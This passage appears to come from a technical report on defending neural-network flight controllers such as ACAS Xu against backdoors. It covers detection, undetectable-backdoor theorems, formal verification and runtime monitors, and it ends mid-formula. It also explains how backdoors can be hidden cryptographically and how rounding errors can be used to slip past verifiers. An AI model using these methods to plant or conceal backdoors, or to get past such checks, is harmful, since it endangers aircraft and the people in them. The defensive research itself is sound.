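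Detectors often overfitted to the models they were trained on. Many still worked when the type of network or its training data changed, but they were very sensitive to factors such as the learning rate, the length of training and the characteristics of the trigger. Methods that worked on images usually needed a lot of adaptation to work on text. Combining detectors from several teams gave a lower average error than the best single entry in 10 of the first 11 rounds, though Reese and colleagues caution that the benefit was less consistent on other held-out data.

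If backdoors are rare, even a good detector would raise mostly false alarms. Suppose it catches 95% of backdoored networks and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones, and one delivered network in a thousand has a backdoor. Then only about one alarm in 50 is genuine. An aviation company would need another way to investigate each alarm. A network that passes could still have a backdoor, since the detector misses one in 20.

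Some false alarms come from real weaknesses in clean models. These models can learn misleading shortcuts from their data, such as associating cows with grass, and Reese and colleagues call the resulting weaknesses "natural trojans". An attacker can sometimes exploit them just like planted triggers, so finding them is useful even though they complicate the search for sabotage.

TrojAI had less success removing backdoors. Teams tried further training on clean data, deleting suspicious nodes, and using the suspect model to train a clean student model. These methods made the attacks succeed less often, but defenders couldn't be certain that nothing of the backdoor remained. Reese and colleagues conclude that completely removing a backdoor without harming the model's normal performance is still unsolved.

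Deleting nodes could be risky in a collision-avoidance network. The usual approach is to delete nodes that stay inactive on clean data, because they might serve the backdoor. But nodes that respond only to a near-collision would also be inactive in most ordinary traffic, and deleting them could damage the network's response in an emergency. For a network this small, training a new one from trusted data with trusted tools would be cheaper and safer. The developer would also need to start from a trusted design, because pruning and retraining rarely remove the layout backdoors that Childress and colleagues describe.

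### Defences for reinforcement learning

BIRD (2023) and SHINE (2024) adapt trigger reconstruction to controllers trained by reinforcement learning. Both search for a trigger that makes the controller behave badly, then train the controller further to ignore it. They rely on unusual rewards to identify the right trigger.

*BehaviorGuard* takes a different approach, watching the controller's actions for unusual behaviour without trying to find a trigger. Its developers observed that backdoored controllers chose actions with slightly different probabilities from clean ones, even when no trigger was present. At each step $t$, the defence calculates a drift score

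$$d_t = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k \left(\frac{p_{t,k} - \mu_k}{\sigma_k}\right)^2$$

where $p_{t,k}$ is the probability that the controller gives to action $k$, and $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the mean and standard deviation of that probability in clean runs. A step counts as abnormal if its score is higher than 95% of the scores from clean runs. After five abnormal steps in a row, the defence starts replacing the controller's action, half of the time, with the most common action from clean runs.

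The developers compared several defences on video games and on a contest between simulated humanoids. The table gives the average score for the games and the percentage of wins for the contest. Dashes mark combinations for which they reported no result.

| Defence | Trigger present? | Breakout | Space Invaders | Pong | Humanoid contest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 445 | 722 | 16.9 | 48.7% |
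| None | Yes | 33 | 114 | 2.1 | 18.3% |
| Neural Cleanse | Yes | 23 | 397 | 0.1 | – |
| STRIP | Yes | 445 | 796 | 15.6 | – |
| BIRD | Yes | 404 | 653 | – | 43.6% |
| SHINE | Yes | 571 | 952 | 17.9 | 47.2% |
| BehaviorGuard | Yes | 518 | 783 | 18.2 | 47.8% |

STRIP did well in the three video games, where the controller's input is an image. The scores varied a lot from game to game. In Breakout, the gap between SHINE and BehaviorGuard was smaller than the standard deviation of either.

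The defences differed more clearly when the attack kept its changes to the rewards within normal limits. On a scale where 1 means the defence fully restored clean performance, BIRD scored 0.64, SHINE 0.72 and BehaviorGuard 1.09. BehaviorGuard was also faster, taking 35 minutes for calibration and 1,000 games, compared with 1.3 hours for BIRD and 6.8 hours for SHINE. These figures come from BehaviorGuard's developers, who say they have not yet tested it against an attacker who deliberately keeps the drift small.

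BehaviorGuard would need major changes before it could protect a collision-avoidance system. Such a system advises "clear of conflict" nearly all the time, so a correct "strong left" in an emergency would be far from the average and might well count as drift. The replacement action is a bigger problem, because the defence picks it by the time elapsed since the start of the run. That can work in a video game that begins the same way each time, but the usual advisory 40 seconds into a flight doesn't depend on where the intruder is now. At one decision per second, waiting for five abnormal steps would also take five seconds of the encounter.

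The same comparison included a 2022 defence with a mathematical guarantee. It finds which combinations of input values normally vary together and discards the rest of the input before the controller receives it. This would remove most of a patch in the corner of a game screen. In Breakout, however, the defence roughly halved the score even when there was no trigger. It would help ACAS Xu even less, because all five inputs vary in normal use, so there is nothing to discard.

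### The 2022 undetectability theorem

All these detectors work only if a backdoor leaves some trace. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors leave no trace any practical detector could find, if certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

In one scenario, a customer pays a service to train a classifier. An honest service runs an agreed training algorithm and delivers a classifier $h$, while a dishonest one delivers a backdoored classifier $\tilde h$ and keeps a secret key. Anyone with the key can change the classifier's answer for any input by altering that input slightly.

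The customer then tries to detect the backdoor with a program $D$, which outputs 1 if it thinks the classifier is backdoored. The program can be anything that runs in "polynomial time", meaning that its running time doesn't explode as the problem gets bigger. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every such program,

$$\big|\Pr[D(\tilde h)=1] - \Pr[D(h)=1]\big| \le \text{negl}(n)$$

Here $n$ measures the size of the problem, and $\text{negl}(n)$ shrinks faster than one divided by any power of $n$. So the program is almost equally likely to flag a clean classifier and a backdoored one.

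The theorem has several versions, depending on what the customer can examine.

| What the detector can examine | Models covered | What has to be hard |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs for inputs of its choice | Any classifier | Reversing a "one-way" function, which is easy to compute forwards |
| All weights and training data | One hidden layer of random cosine features | Finding short vectors in high-dimensional lattices |
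| All weights and training data | One hidden layer of random ReLU nodes | Finding a planted group of mutually linked points in a random network |

In the first version, the backdoored classifier changes its answer only for inputs that carry a valid digital signature, which nobody can produce without the secret key. A customer who can only query the model can't feasibly find even one input on which the clean and backdoored models differ. But Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the signature check from someone who reads the weights.

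The other two versions are more surprising because they hold even if the customer sees everything. They cover networks whose hidden layer is a set of fixed random numbers, so the service trains only the final layer. The dishonest service follows the agreed algorithm on the agreed data, but replaces the random numbers with others that look random and contain a hidden pattern. To distinguish them from truly random numbers, the customer would have to solve one of the hard problems in the table.

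Nobody has proved that these problems are hard, though much of modern cryptography depends on the first two being hard. The theorem also doesn't cover how to get the altered input into a real system. It assumes that the attacker can adjust the input numbers precisely, which is much easier with a loan application than with a camera on an aircraft.

Undetectable backdoors also complicate certifying a classifier against adversarial examples. Suppose a training method produced classifiers with no adversarial examples. If someone can plant an undetectable backdoor in them, no efficient test can distinguish a perfectly robust classifier from one in which every input has an adversarial example.

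Later work has weakened one of the white-box results. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out that in the cosine version, someone without the key can efficiently find changes to the input that are at least as effective as the attacker's, so the key gives its owner no advantage. The customer's network is still vulnerable, however, and if nobody can tell it from a clean one, the same search must also succeed on clean networks of this type.

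### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender may not need to detect a backdoor in order to disable it. The 2022 paper itself proposes smoothing, in which the defender runs the network on many slightly altered copies of the input and averages the results:

$$\bar h(x) = \mathbb{E}_z\,[\,h(x+z)\,]$$

where $z$ is random noise. If the attacker's change to the input is much smaller than the noise, it makes almost no difference to the average. The defender needs to know roughly how large that change could be, because the guarantee fails for larger ones. More noise gives more protection but makes the network less accurate.

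Smoothing would easily suppress a narrow trigger in ACAS Xu. Suppose the noise spreads each of the five inputs evenly over a window 10% as wide as that input's range, and the trigger covers 2% of each range. Even at the centre of the trigger region, only $0.2^5$ of the altered copies, or about 0.03%, would activate the backdoor. But the window for headings would be 36 degrees wide, and averaging over such different encounters could easily produce a bad advisory. The proof that smoothing preserves accuracy assumes that the right answer changes gradually, but the right advisory can switch abruptly from left to right.

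Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, use what the defender knows about the correct answers instead. The idea is easiest to follow when the correct answer is a simple linear function, for which

$$f(x) = f(x+r) - f(r)$$

for any $r$. To evaluate an input $x$, the defender picks a random $r$, asks the model about $x+r$ and about $r$, and subtracts. Each question looks random to the model, so the attacker's carefully prepared $x$ never reaches it. If the model is wrong on only a small share of inputs, repeating this with several values of $r$ and taking the most common result gives the right answer.

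The method needs no access to the weights and works even against undetectable backdoors. However, the function that gives the correct answers must have a suitable structure, and the proofs cover functions that are close to linear, close to polynomial, or made up mainly of a few strong wave-like patterns. Collision-avoidance advice probably doesn't fit any of these, and recognising aircraft in photographs isn't known to. A function that estimates a physical quantity, such as a helicopter's weight, might suit the method better.

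Further training is the most common way to try to remove a backdoor, but it isn't guaranteed to work. Goldwasser, Kim and their co-authors proved that anyone can rewrite a network so that it gives exactly the same outputs but ordinary training steps no longer change it. The rewrite adds one layer, which an engineer could notice by comparing the network with the approved design.

### When defence is possible

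Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, asked which kinds of model a defender can protect while they are in use. They describe a game with four steps:

1. The attacker chooses a clean function $f$ and the distribution that inputs come from.
2. Chance picks a trigger $x^*$ from that distribution.
3. The attacker produces a backdoored function $f^*$, which gives a different answer from $f$ at the trigger but disagrees with it on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs.
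4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, and has to work out which.

The defender here has an advantage over the customer in the 2022 theorem because the defender is given the suspicious input. One strategy is to train a fresh model on the function's answers to a modest number of random inputs, then compare the model's prediction for the suspicious input with the function's answer. The sample is small enough that it probably contains no inputs on which the backdoored function is wrong, so the fresh model learns the clean behaviour. The defender repeats this many times and takes a majority vote.

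If computing time is no object, the best achievable chance of success is roughly

$$1 - c\,\varepsilon\,\text{VC}(\mathcal F)$$

where $c$ is some constant and $\text{VC}(\mathcal F)$, the VC dimension, measures how flexible the family of functions is. It is the largest number of inputs for which the family can produce every possible pattern of yes and no answers. A very flexible family can hide a change at one input without looking unusual anywhere else.

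A smaller trigger region is harder to find by random testing but easier to guard against by checking inputs as they arrive, because the backdoored function differs from the clean one on fewer inputs. For a network the size of ACAS Xu's, a generous estimate of the VC dimension is about a million. If inputs are spread evenly, the trigger region from the start of this section gives an $\varepsilon\,\text{VC}(\mathcal F)$ of about 0.003, which suggests that defence is possible in principle.

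The procedure in that proof could take an impractically long time. Christiano and colleagues therefore also considered defenders with limited computing power. They proved that a defender can efficiently protect any family of functions that a program can efficiently learn from examples. But they proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient defence exists for the family of all reasonably sized computer circuits, because an attacker can scramble a circuit so thoroughly that nobody can tell what it does.

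Decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, are especially easy to defend when all inputs are equally likely. A backdoor that affects very few inputs has to be at the end of a long chain of questions, so the defender only has to count the questions that led to an answer. Nobody has found an equally simple check for neural networks.

The assumption that the trigger is random is the weak point for aviation, because a real attacker would choose the trigger deliberately. Christiano and colleagues explain that defence is then impossible in general, since the defender can't tell which of two equally plausible functions is the original. Engineers working on ACAS Xu can get round this problem because the lookup table records what the function is supposed to do. They could train several independent networks from the table and treat any serious disagreement with the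 suspect network as a warning.

In a more recent reply, *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) proved that an attacker who plants a backdoor only by changing labels in the training data can't hide the trigger condition behind cryptography. The backdoor works only if the network can learn to recognise the trigger from the poisoned examples. In that case, a defender with equally many examples, correctly marked as triggers or non-triggers, can run the same training and learn to recognise it too.

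The result holds only if the attacker can't tamper with the weights or the random numbers, and the poisoned examples resemble the inputs on which the backdoor will later work. Most importantly, the defender needs examples of the trigger. Kaneko notes that these might come from deliberate attack exercises or from analysing an incident, but the second source is available only after an incident has happened.

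### Does the theorem reach small networks trained in the open?

The 2022 theorem doesn't show that anyone could hide an undetectable backdoor in an ACAS Xu network. The version for detectors that can only query the model applies in theory to every classifier, but the input must be long enough to contain a digital signature. An ACAS Xu network's five inputs, at 32 bits each, provide 160 bits, while common signatures need several hundred. An attacker flying a drone also couldn't control the last few bits of a measured distance or angle. The maker of a flight network can read its weights, so the maker isn't limited to queries.

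The proofs that hidden behaviour can escape someone who reads the weights cover networks with a single hidden layer of random, untrained numbers, whereas ACAS Xu networks have six hidden layers, all adjusted by training. Bogdanov and colleagues extended the result to deep networks, but only when the first layer is random, stays fixed during training, and compresses many inputs into fewer values. The first layer of an ACAS Xu network instead expands five inputs into a larger number of values. Their result also assumes that the searcher has limited computing power, since an exhaustive search would find the hidden behaviour.

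Size also matters because cryptographic hardness describes how difficult a problem becomes as it grows, and very small cases can be easy. In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) compare this with factoring a number into primes, which is hard for large numbers in general but easy for small ones. They worked with up to 128 inputs and warn that even this may be too few for the hardness results to be meaningful. With five inputs, the underlying lattice problem would be trivial.

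The white-box attack relies on the service substituting its own random numbers during training. Open training prevents this by having the buyer supply the numbers or several parties generate them together. The buyer can then repeat the training and check that the weights match. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest much the same remedy but warn that it is harder to apply when the buyer also relies on the service's expertise to choose the data and the method.

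Cryptography doesn't prevent engineers from detecting a backdoor in a small network, but the detectors described above may still miss one. If the network has only five inputs, engineers may also be able to prove properties over whole ranges of inputs.

Hidden behaviour is harder to rule out in camera networks, because they have many thousands of inputs and their developers often start from weights that another organisation trained. Choudhary and colleagues report extending the white-box guarantee to trained image classifiers of standard designs, with a loss of 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points of accuracy on one common set of images. A buyer might notice a loss that large by comparing the model with a trustworthy clean one. Without a clean model, the buyer is in much the same position as the customer in the 2022 theorem and shouldn't take a clean result from a detector as proof that the weights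 are safe.

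## Formal verification of neural networks

A test covers one input at a time, and a detector looks for traces that a backdoor may not leave. Formal verification instead proves that a stated property holds for every input in a given range, including all those that nobody tested. For a network $N$, a set of inputs $X$ and a set of acceptable outputs $Y$, the claim is

$$\forall x \in X:\; N(x) \in Y$$

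A program called a verifier searches for a counterexample, which is an input in $X$ whose output falls outside $Y$. If it proves that none exists, the property holds. If it finds one, engineers can run that input through the network to confirm the failure. Often the verifier runs out of time before doing either.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Take a network with one input $x$ between −1 and 1, two hidden nodes and one output:

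$$h_1 = \max(0, x), \qquad h_2 = \max(0, -x), \qquad y = h_1 + h_2$$

Suppose the property to prove is that $y$ stays below 1.5. The crudest method, interval bounds, computes a lowest and a highest possible value for each node, layer by layer. Here $h_1$ and $h_2$ both lie between 0 and 1, so the method bounds $y$ between 0 and 2, which doesn't prove the property. The bound is too loose because it includes the case where both nodes equal 1, which can't happen, since one equals 1 only when $x = 1$ and the other only when $x = -1$.

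Case splitting removes the impossible combination. If $x \ge 0$, then $h_2$ is zero and $y$ is at most 1. If $x < 0$, then $h_1$ is zero and $y$ is again at most 1. These cases cover every input, so the property holds. If the property required $y$ to stay below 0.8, the same split would produce a counterexample, because the network is $y = x$ for $x \ge 0$, and $x = 0.9$ exceeds the limit.

The best current tools use sloping lines as bounds instead of fixed numbers. Over this range, $h_1$ never rises above the line $(1+x)/2$, and $h_2$ never rises above $(1-x)/2$. Adding the two lines cancels $x$ and gives $y \le 1$ without any splitting.

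Each split on a ReLU node doubles the number of cases, so splitting on all 300 nodes in an ACAS Xu network would give $2^{300}$ cases. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network. A practical verifier has to settle most nodes without splitting on them.

### Reluplex on the ACAS Xu networks

Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard way of solving systems of linear constraints. It represents each node by two variables, one for the value before the cut-off at zero and one for the value after it. It initially allows the two values to be inconsistent, then repairs the inconsistencies one at a time. The program splits a node into two cases only when that node has needed five repairs. Katz and colleagues found that splitting about 10% of the nodes was often enough to settle the rest.

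The first comparison tested Reluplex against five general-purpose solvers on eight easy questions, with a limit of four hours per question. Reluplex answered all eight, while Gurobi, the best of the others, answered three.

They then checked ten properties of the 45 prototype networks. The times in the table are totals for all the networks for which the check gave a result.

| Property | Situation and requirement | Networks | Result | Hours |
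|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ1 | Distant, much slower intruder: score for "clear of conflict" stays under a limit | 45 | 41 held, 4 unfinished | 109.6 |
| φ2 | Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | 1 held, 35 failed | 23.0 |
| φ3 | Intruder close ahead and approaching: not "clear of conflict" | 42 | All held | 7.8 |
| φ4 | Intruder close ahead, flying away more slowly: not "clear of conflict" | 42 | All held | 3.5 |
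| φ5 | Intruder near, approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Held | 5.4 |
| φ6 | Intruder far enough away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Held | 50.1 |
| φ7 | Large vertical separation: no strong turn | 1 | Unfinished | – |
| φ8 | Large vertical separation after "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Failed | 11.1 |
| φ9 | Intruder nearby after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | Held | 27.7 |
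| φ10 | Intruder far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Held | 5.5 |

The finished checks took about ten days of computing. Katz and colleagues judged the φ2 failures acceptable because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advisory. The φ8 failure was a real error, in which the network's output differed from the lookup table. Simulations had already shown this discrepancy, and the developers planned to correct it by retraining.

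### The tools in 2026

Verifiers have become much faster since then. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports results for 13 tools on 30 sets of problems. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports that the previous round had 8 teams and 25 sets.

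The ACAS Xu set contains 186 questions, with φ1 to φ4 extended to all 45 networks. Three tools (α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT) solved every question within the limit of 116 seconds per question. Their results matched, with the property holding in 139 cases and failing in 47. Judging by its place in the list, φ7 was among the failures, and α,β-CROWN found a counterexample in 0.37 seconds. Vibecheck proved φ6 in 8.4 seconds, compared with 50 hours for Reluplex. Some of the speedup comes from newer hardware, including graphics processors.

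The 47 failures are less serious than they sound. By the same ordering, 39 concern φ2. Another six are failures of φ3 and φ4 in networks that Katz and colleagues had deliberately left out. Those networks handle encounters at least a minute away from losing vertical separation, where "clear of conflict" may well be the right advice. The other two concern φ7 and φ8.

Vibecheck, which its developers wrote in two months with an AI coding assistant, came second overall. The competition recorded no wrong answers from it and one from the winner, α,β-CROWN. Several other tools did much worse, including NeuralSAT, which came fourth and had 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. An aviation company that wants to rely on a proof would do well to run at least two independently written verifiers.

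### Why a proof can cover an unknown trigger

If a verifier proves that the network does not output the attacker's chosen action for any input in $X$, then no trigger in $X$ can activate the backdoor. The engineers don't need to know what the trigger is, how narrow it is or how it got there. They also don't need the training data or a clean network for comparison.

SoundnessBench, one of the competition's problem sets, comes close to testing this. It contains counterexamples deliberately hidden where the usual guided search has trouble finding them, and a simple tool that relied on such a search found none. Of the 60 properties, α,β-CROWN proved 14 and found counterexamples to 45. It also gave one wrong answer, the only one from a winning tool on this set. PyRAT found only 7 counterexamples, so success at finding a planted flaw depends a lot on the verifier. However, a tool that fails to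 find one should report "unknown" rather than "safe".

This is consistent with the 2022 theorem on undetectable backdoors, which applies only to detectors that run in a reasonable time. A verifier might take impractically long to check a network built to hide a backdoor cryptographically.

The argument has three weak points. The proven property may allow the harmful action, a series of individually acceptable advisories may still lead to a collision, and the aircraft may run a slightly different version of the network than the one verified.

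### A property that allows harmful turns

Property φ3 applies when the intruder is almost directly ahead and flying towards the ownship. With distances in feet, angles in radians and speeds in feet per second, the conditions are

$$1500 \le \rho \le 1800,\quad |\theta| \le 0.06,\quad \psi \ge 3.10,\quad v_{\text{own}} \ge 980,\quad v_{\text{int}} \ge 960$$

Under φ3, the network must not give "clear of conflict" the best score, so any turn satisfies the property. If the intruder is slightly to the left and a backdoored network advises "strong left", φ3 still holds, and the verifier will correctly prove it.

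In this region even the correct turn would barely help. The aircraft are closing at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they are less than a second from meeting. In that time a strong turn moves the ownship sideways by only about 22 feet. The decisions that could prevent the collision come much earlier, at distances that φ3 doesn't cover. φ3 covers only about one forty-millionth of the input space, so it leaves almost all of that space open to an attacker.

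Properties φ5 and φ9 are stricter because they name the one acceptable advisory, so proving them rules out a backdoor that gives any other advisory within their regions. Engineers could derive many more such properties from the lookup table by finding each grid cell where the table gives the same advisory at every corner and requiring the network to give that advisory throughout the cell. This would catch a backdoor hidden between those grid points. It wouldn't cover cells where the correct advisory changes, and many of the proofs would fail because of unintentional errors in the network rather than backdoors.

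The failure of φ7 shows how those honest errors can hide a deliberate fault. This property covers the full input range of its network and forbids strong turns altogether, so a proof would have ruled out every backdoor in that network that forces a strong turn. But the verifier found a counterexample, which doesn't show whether someone planted the fault. A tool that stops at the first counterexample may also miss a second, deliberate fault elsewhere. The tool NNV can compute all the failing inputs for some networks. Otherwise the developers have to correct the error and run the proof again until it succeeds.

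### Good advisories that add up to a collision

All the properties above concern a single decision. To find out whether the prototype keeps aircraft apart, Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, combined the networks with a model of how the aircraft move. This is called closed-loop verification because each advisory changes the next input.

The analysis worked backwards from near mid-air collisions, the aviation term for situations in which the aircraft have lost vertical separation and are less than 500 feet apart horizontally. It divided these situations into 1,267,200 groups. For each group, a program calculated where the aircraft could have been one second earlier, kept only the situations in which the networks would have given the advisory that led there, and repeated the process. If the program got back to a point beyond the system's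 range of about 60,000 feet, it had found a complete encounter that ends in a near mid-air collision.

Bak and Tran rounded the positions, speeds and headings before feeding them to the networks, so the program only had to run each network on a finite list of inputs. Whenever the program found an unsafe encounter, they replayed that encounter on the original system without rounding.

The search usually found a real failure in under a minute. In one encounter, a faster intruder approached from behind while the ownship was already moving away from the intruder's path. The networks commanded a turn back into that path, which brought the two aircraft closer than they would have come without the system.

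Another encounter ended badly a few seconds after the advisory switched from "weak left" to "strong right". At the moment of the switch, the intruder was passing directly behind the ownship, so the input angle jumped from −180 to 180 degrees even though the intruder had hardly moved. Bak and Tran consider this jump a strong candidate for the cause.

These failures came from the same family of networks that had passed φ3 and φ4. They occurred even though the sensors were perfect, the ownship obeyed every advisory immediately, and the intruder flew straight at a constant speed. The study checked the distance only once a second, which could miss some failures but can't create false ones.

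Random testing is a poor way to find such encounters. When both aircraft stayed at the same height, 1.5 million random simulations found about 17 unsafe encounters on average. When the aircraft were climbing or descending relative to each other, the average was 0.07, or roughly one in 21 million simulations.

These encounters are embedded flaws if an attacker could reproduce them, but a small drone would probably be too slow to do so. In the unsafe simulations with both aircraft at the same height, the intruder averaged 998 feet per second (about 590 knots) and the ownship 133. One counterexample from the backward search required the intruder to fly at 390 feet per second (about 230 knots).

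Bak and Tran also proved that, under their assumptions, the system with rounded inputs always avoids the intruder if the ownship flies at between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. The proof took 32 minutes, but it covers only speeds above an airliner's normal cruise. The system was still unsafe when the ownship flew at 950 to 1,000 feet per second.

Rounding the inputs in flight would also be a useful defence against backdoors. A trigger could work only if it included one of the rounded inputs, and engineers could run the network on every rounded input in advance. With steps of 250 feet, 50 feet per second and 1.5 degrees, each network would have roughly 23 billion possible inputs, which is feasible to test for such small networks. Engineers would still need the lookup table to identify wrong answers, and the rounding would probably make the advisories slightly less accurate.

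### Rounding errors and the network that flies

Most verifiers treat the network's arithmetic as exact, but the aircraft computer rounds its results, and the verifier rounds its own calculations too. When two advisories have almost equal scores, the aircraft computer may select a different one from the one the proof implies.

*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) showed that an attacker can exploit rounding errors that a verifier ignores. It presented images for which a verifier had guaranteed the network's answer, but the running network gave a different one. Because rounding depends on the hardware and software, a proof that holds on the developer's workstation may not hold on the avionics.

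The danger is greater when the attacker supplies the network, because the attacker can then choose weights that mislead the verifier. Jia and Rinard demonstrated this too. In 2021, Zombori and others showed that such a network could contain a backdoor that a verifier missed. They proposed defending against this attack by changing the weights very slightly, but expected other attacks to get round that defence. An ordinary verifier's approval is therefore not enough reason for a buyer to accept an outside supplier's network.

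Honest users may also have got wrong answers from a verifier. Reluplex reported that φ2 failed on 35 of 36 networks, but the 2026 results for those networks, read in order, show 34 failures. For each of the other two networks, at least five modern tools agree that the property holds. Rounding in Reluplex is a likely explanation for the discrepancy, although a small difference between the copies of the network could also explain it. Katz and colleagues had warned that Reluplex's arithmetic did not guarantee correct results.

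A verifier can allow for rounding errors by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that its range always contains the true value. PyRAT's developers say that it accounts for rounding on CPUs, but they make no such claim for GPUs. Jia and Rinard recommend modelling the arithmetic of both the verifier and the installed network, or using networks that calculate in whole numbers. Engineers can also require the gap between the scores of the best and second-best advisories to exceed the largest possible rounding error, which should be easy to estimate for a network as small as ACAS Xu's.

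The 2026 competition tightened its rules on counterexamples. Earlier rounds accepted ones that broke the stated limits by a small tolerance, so in principle one tool could prove a property while another received credit for disproving it. Counterexamples must now meet the input limits exactly, and those that depend on an output tolerance no longer count against another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues also want verifiers eventually to produce proofs that a separate program can check. This would be valuable in aviation because the checker could be much simpler than the verifier, and so easier to qualify.

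Even a proof that handles rounding perfectly would cover only the network given to the verifier. Engineers need to run the proof on the compressed version and have separate evidence that the compiler added nothing.

### Proving that a network has no backdoor

Some researchers have tried to prove the absence of a backdoor without first listing forbidden actions. Pham and Sun did this for image classifiers in 2022, looking for the same kind of trigger as Neural Cleanse. For a patch pattern $\Delta$ and a target class $t$, the verifier tries to show that no single pattern works on every image in a sample $S$:

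$$\nexists\,\Delta:\quad N(x \text{ with } \Delta) = t \quad \text{for all } x \in S$$

Researchers have combined formal proofs with statistical sampling to rule out backdoor triggers that succeed more often than a chosen rate. Unlike Neural Cleanse, this method can give a guarantee when it finds no trigger. The guarantee covers only the size and type of trigger that the engineers specify, and a backdoor that works on just a few images could escape detection.

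For a controller, it makes more sense to limit how sharply the scores can change. Katz and colleagues call this global robustness. For each advisory $a$, whose score is $N_a$, it requires

$$\|x_1 - x_2\| \le \delta \;\Rightarrow\; |N_a(x_1) - N_a(x_2)| \le \varepsilon$$

for all pairs of inputs. A backdoor with a very narrow trigger has to change the scores a lot over a short distance, so a tight enough limit would rule it out. A wider trigger could stay within the limit. Proving the property means analysing two copies of the network at once, which doubles the number of nodes, and in 2017 Katz and colleagues managed it only for small networks.

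Current tools handle pairs of networks much better, because the competition's new format for properties allows several networks in one question. Ladner and colleagues do not describe a new set of questions called "isomorphic ACAS Xu", but its name suggests that it tests whether two networks behave alike. α,β-CROWN proved 46 of the set's 50 properties and disproved the other 4. Engineers could use such proofs to compare a supplier's network with one they had trained from the table. The two would probably differ too much for a proof to succeed everywhere, but engineers could then inspect the places where it failed.

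### How far proof extends to vision

Verifiers can now handle some large image networks. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of VGG16, a classifier with 138 million weights and biases, and 66 of 72 properties of a simplified object detector. On two small vision transformers, a newer type of image network, it proved 123 of 200 properties. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200, but that result needs caution because the set contains few known counterexamples, so a tool that wrongly reports success might not be caught.

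These proofs cover much less than those for ACAS Xu. Most start from one photograph and show that small changes to its pixels don't change the network's output. For the transformers, the changes were limited to $1/255$ of the brightness range. A trigger sticker changes a few pixels by a large amount, so such a proof doesn't cover it. Engineers also can't extend the proof to every picture of an aircraft, because nobody has a mathematical description of that set.

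Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this usually makes it less accurate. One such network in the competition correctly classified 83.5% of a standard set of small photographs, but a verifier could prove for only 66.0% of the set that the answer stayed right when each pixel changed by up to $2/255$. Tools still cannot verify some designs. No tool proved any of the 45 properties for a set of road-sign networks whose weights are mostly restricted to 1 and −1, although α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36.

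Another approach reduces the number of inputs. One set of questions in the competition concerns a network that steers a taxiing aircraft using camera images. Researchers placed an image generator in front of it, so the combined network takes only four numbers: the distance from the centre line, the heading error, and two that vary the surroundings. Nine tools answered all 60 questions. The proofs cover every scene the generator can produce within the stated ranges, but those scenes would probably not include a trigger painted on a real taxiway.

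## Limiting the harm with monitors and backup controllers

A network that has passed every available test and proof may still contain a flaw, so engineers can limit what it can do to the aircraft. In runtime assurance, a simpler and more trustworthy program monitors the network in flight and can override it.

The best-known form is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller that nobody has to trust, a high-assurance controller that keeps the system safe but may perform worse, and a decision module that switches between them. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares the arrangement to a driving instructor's car, with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes.

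Many times a second, the system goes through these steps:

1. The untrusted network reads the sensors and proposes a command.
2. The monitor works out where the aircraft could be by the next check if it obeyed.
3. If the backup controller could still recover from there, the command goes through.
4. If not, the backup takes over.

The backup doesn't have to do the network's job. If the network is landing the aircraft, the backup might only need to climb away.

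### The latest safe moment to switch

Suppose a network is guiding a drone that must stay above 500 feet, and the drone is descending at 100 feet per second. The backup can slow the descent by 25 feet per second every second, so a pull-up takes 4 seconds. The drone descends at an average of 50 feet per second during that time and loses 200 feet. It loses another 100 feet if the monitor and switch take a second to act. With a 50-foot margin for altimeter error, the monitor has to switch at 850 feet or higher. In general,

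$$h_{\text{switch}} = h_{\min} + v\,d + \frac{v^2}{2a} + m$$

where $v$ is the descent rate, $d$ the delay, $a$ the deceleration in the pull-up and $m$ the margin.

| Situation | Lost during the delay | Lost in the pull-up | Switch at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady descent at 100 ft/s | 100 ft | 200 ft | 850 ft |
| Steady descent at 200 ft/s | 200 ft | 800 ft | 1,550 ft |
| 100 ft/s, but the network dives during the delay | 112.5 ft | 312.5 ft | 975 ft |

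The second row shows why a fixed altitude alarm isn't enough. The third row allows for sabotage. A backdoored network could push the nose down during the one second before the backup takes over, so the monitor should be designed for the worst command the drone could physically follow rather than for the network's usual behaviour.

The same idea works for limits on speed, position or g-forces. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, define the recoverable states by simulating the backup. Let $\varphi_b(\theta, x)$ be the aircraft's state after the backup has flown it for $\theta$ seconds from state $x$. Let $h$ be negative whenever the aircraft breaks a limit, and let $h_b$ be negative outside a smaller region where the backup can keep the aircraft safe indefinitely. Then $x$ is recoverable if

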